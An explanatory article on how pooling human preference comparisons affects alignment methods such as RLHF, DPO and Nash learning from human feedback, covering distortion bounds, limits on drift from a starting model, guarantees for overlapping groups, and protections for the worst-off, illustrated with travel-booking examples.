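If each person answers several questions, a method could use patterns within each person's answers. For example, if travellers compared the same two hotels twice and answered independently each time, 61 per cent would make the same choice both times between the step-free hotel and an ordinary one, compared with 50 per cent for two ordinary hotels. But the limit still applies to any method that gives almost no probability to an option that loses a majority vote against every other option. Most sensible voting rules have this property, as do the training methods discussed here.

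### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It treats training as a game in which each of two players chooses a policy, which may pick its answers at random. A randomly chosen person compares one answer drawn from each policy, and the player whose answer they prefer wins. The goal is to find a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy.

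If one option beats every other by majority, the method always picks that option. If the majority preferences form a cycle, it mixes the options, picking each with a set probability. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, it picks each package a third of the time. In a less even cycle, A might beat B in 55 per cent of comparisons, B beat C in 65 per cent and C beat A in 60 per cent. The method then picks A half the time, B a third and C a sixth. Any package compared with this mix wins exactly half of its comparisons. A language model has too many possible answers for developers to compute the mix directly, so they train the model against earlier versions of itself.

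The proof of the guarantee is short. When β is 4.6, the response curve is steepest at a gap of zero, where its slope is 1.149, and it rises by 0.49 between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1. Gölz and colleagues use these two numbers to put a straight line above the curve. For any two policies X and Y,

X's win rate against Y − 0.5 ≤ 1.149 × (X's average utility) − 0.49 × (Y's average utility).

Let X be the policy from Nash learning and Y the policy with the highest average utility. X wins at least half the time against Y, so the left side is at least zero. Y's average utility is therefore at most 1.149 / 0.49 = 2.34 times X's, so Nash learning achieves at least 43 per cent of the best possible average utility.

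RLHF has a weaker guarantee than Nash learning. If training can move the policy any distance from the starting model, RLHF always picks the option with the highest Borda count, which may not have the highest average utility. The proof must apply the straight-line step twice, which gives an upper bound on distortion of 2.34², or about 5.5. Alipour and Goyal's formula from the previous section lowers this bound to about 4.7. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, or twice that of Nash learning. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

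These results also apply to public leaderboards that rank language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to many users' votes. The top-ranked model's average utility could be lower than another model's by a factor of about β.

### When training must stay close to the starting model

In practice, developers limit how far training can move a model, so the fair comparison is with the best policy within the same limit. Nash learning's guarantee of about β/2 holds for any starting model and limit, but RLHF can do far worse.

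Suppose people compare a city break, a cruise and a private villa. Of every 100 travellers, 96 value the villa at 1, the city break at 0.22 and the cruise at 0. The other four value the cruise at 1 and both the villa and the city break at 0. With β at 4.6, the cruise beats the villa in 4.9 per cent of comparisons, and the city break beats the villa in 4.6 per cent. If nearly all the comparisons involve the villa, the reward model will score the cruise above the city break.

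This does no harm if the assistant can recommend the villa, which has the highest score. But suppose the starting model recommends the city break and the cruise equally often and almost never recommends the villa. A limit on drift from that model may keep the villa rare while letting training shift probability freely between the other two. RLHF then moves almost all the probability to the cruise, although the city break has 5.3 times the cruise's average utility and would beat it in 70 per cent of direct comparisons.

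The loss grows quickly with β. Suppose β is 10 and the majority grows from 96 per cent to all but two of 10,000 travellers, each valuing the city break at 0.1. The two cruise lovers are enough to mislead the reward model, even though the city break's average utility is 500 times the cruise's. The table gives the general results for large β.

| Method | No limit on drift | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
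| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large, even for a fixed β, if the two options to be compared are not selected independently. This can happen on a leaderboard that deliberately matches new models with highly ranked ones.

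### When the comparisons match the model's answers

The villa example depends on people comparing options that the starting model almost never recommends. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. It addresses a case that the earlier paper left open.

The earlier paper set no limit on how much the options in the comparisons could differ from the starting model's answers. Oko and colleagues set an upper limit, B, on the logarithm of the ratio of how often each option appears in the comparisons to how often the starting model produces it. They also study a version of RLHF that clips the rewards so that very high or low scores can't dominate.

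For a representative range of limits on drift, they find that the distortion grows in proportion to β × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are identical, the distortion is at most a constant times β, which is the best possible rate of growth. In the villa example, a developer could make them identical by having people compare the starting model's recommendations. The villa would rarely appear, and the reward model would learn mainly from comparisons between the city break and the cruise.

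B grows slowly because it is a logarithm. It is about 6.9 if an option is 1,000 times as common in the comparisons as in the model's answers, and 13.8 if it is a million times as common. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* therefore describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down simply because users disagree. But these results hold only up to a constant factor, so RLHF may still lose several times as much as Nash learning at a given β.

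### Guarantees for groups

An average can be high even when some people get a bad result. If the assistant always books A for the 100 employees, the forty get 0.1 instead of the 0.9 they could have had, a distortion of 9 for that group. If it always books B, the distortion for the sixty is only 1.2.

An assistant with information about its users can give different people different recommendations. If users fall into groups that don't overlap, a designer can apply Nash learning to each group separately. But a traveller may be a parent, a wheelchair user and a business traveller at once. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain too few people to learn from.

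*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that avoids splitting the data in this way. The method keeps a mix of options for each group. When a user arrives, it blends the mixes for all of that user's groups, and the user makes one comparison. It then uses the answer to adjust those groups' mixes and how much each group counts in later blends. The final policy averages the blends from all of training.

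With enough data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, about 2.34 when β is 4.6, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of users needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but also grows as the smallest group shrinks. If the members of a group share a favourite option and the limit on drift allows the assistant to pick it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

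Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned each person's ratings into a single comparison and used other people's ratings to measure the results. The method's average distortion for the worst-off of six overlapping groups was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population. Picking a coffee at random scored 1.12, so the worst-off group did better under random choice than under Nash learning.

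In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The highest distortion for any group was 1.07 with the method, compared with 1.36 with Nash learning. The researchers chose the groups after looking at some of the data and included groups whose tastes differed from the average, so the gains may be smaller for other groups. The method protects only the groups that the designer names, and it requires knowing who belongs to them both during and after training.

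### Who gains and who loses

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under two assumptions, a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on each person as a lottery. For each question, the lottery picks one of the people who labelled it and gives the answer that person would choose. The assumptions are that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that each question is as common in training as it will be in use.

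If the employees answer firmly, this lottery recommends A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, which gives an average utility of 0.50. Always booking B would give 0.66. These figures apply to a model that picks each answer as often as people do, before stronger training pushes it further towards the winner. The result also means that someone who labels twice as many examples of a question has twice the influence on the model's answer, whether or not the developer intended this.

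Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model answers for the Community Alignment dataset. They measured each person's gain or loss relative to a model that picks between two answers at random. Some people were worse off under pooled RLHF, some under the policy with the highest average utility, and some under a lottery that gives every person an equal chance of deciding.

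A designer can prevent this by setting a floor and choosing the policy with the highest average among those that leave no one below it. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. For the 100 employees, always booking B leaves each of the sixty 0.05 worse off than a coin toss between the packages would. If the designer allows a loss of at most 0.02, the assistant can book B no more than 70 per cent of the time, and the average falls from 0.66 to 0.58. Allowing no loss requires the coin toss, which averages 0.53.

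An assistant that makes many decisions can meet floors more easily, because someone who loses on one decision can gain on another. Floors still lowered the average in the Community Alignment data, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of the drop came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with almost everyone else's.

### What a designer can do

The simplest step is to record who gave each answer. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between the mountains and the beach, while another population is split evenly between people who love the mountains and people who love the beach. Asking each person once gives a 50–50 split in both populations. If the designer asks everyone twice, indifferent people repeat their first answer half the time, while people who pick their favourite 99 per cent of the time repeat it 98 per cent of the time. Halpern and colleagues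 describe research showing that, under some assumptions about how utilities depend on features, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people a population contains and how common each type is. The designer can then maximise average utility or protect the worst-off.

A designer can also ask how strongly people prefer an option, but this gives them a reason to exaggerate. If the sixty employees all report that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, A's average rises to 0.64 and B's falls to 0.36, so A wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery with equal chances removes this incentive, because nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. But the lottery ignores strength altogether, so its worst-case distortion is unlimited. In the four datasets they studied, which also covered kidney allocation, food donations and dilemmas for self-driving cars, it lost only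 a limited share of the best average.

If people don't have to share the same outcome, serving each group separately avoids the conflict. If the assistant books A for the sixty employees and B for the forty, the average utility is 0.72, higher than with any single package. Halpern and colleagues mention several ways to do this with language models, including training a reward model for each group, showing users several answers, and adapting a model to each person from a few comparisons. They warn that a model adapted to each user may reinforce that user's existing views. If all 100 employees have to travel together, the company still has to decide how much the sixty should give up for the forty.
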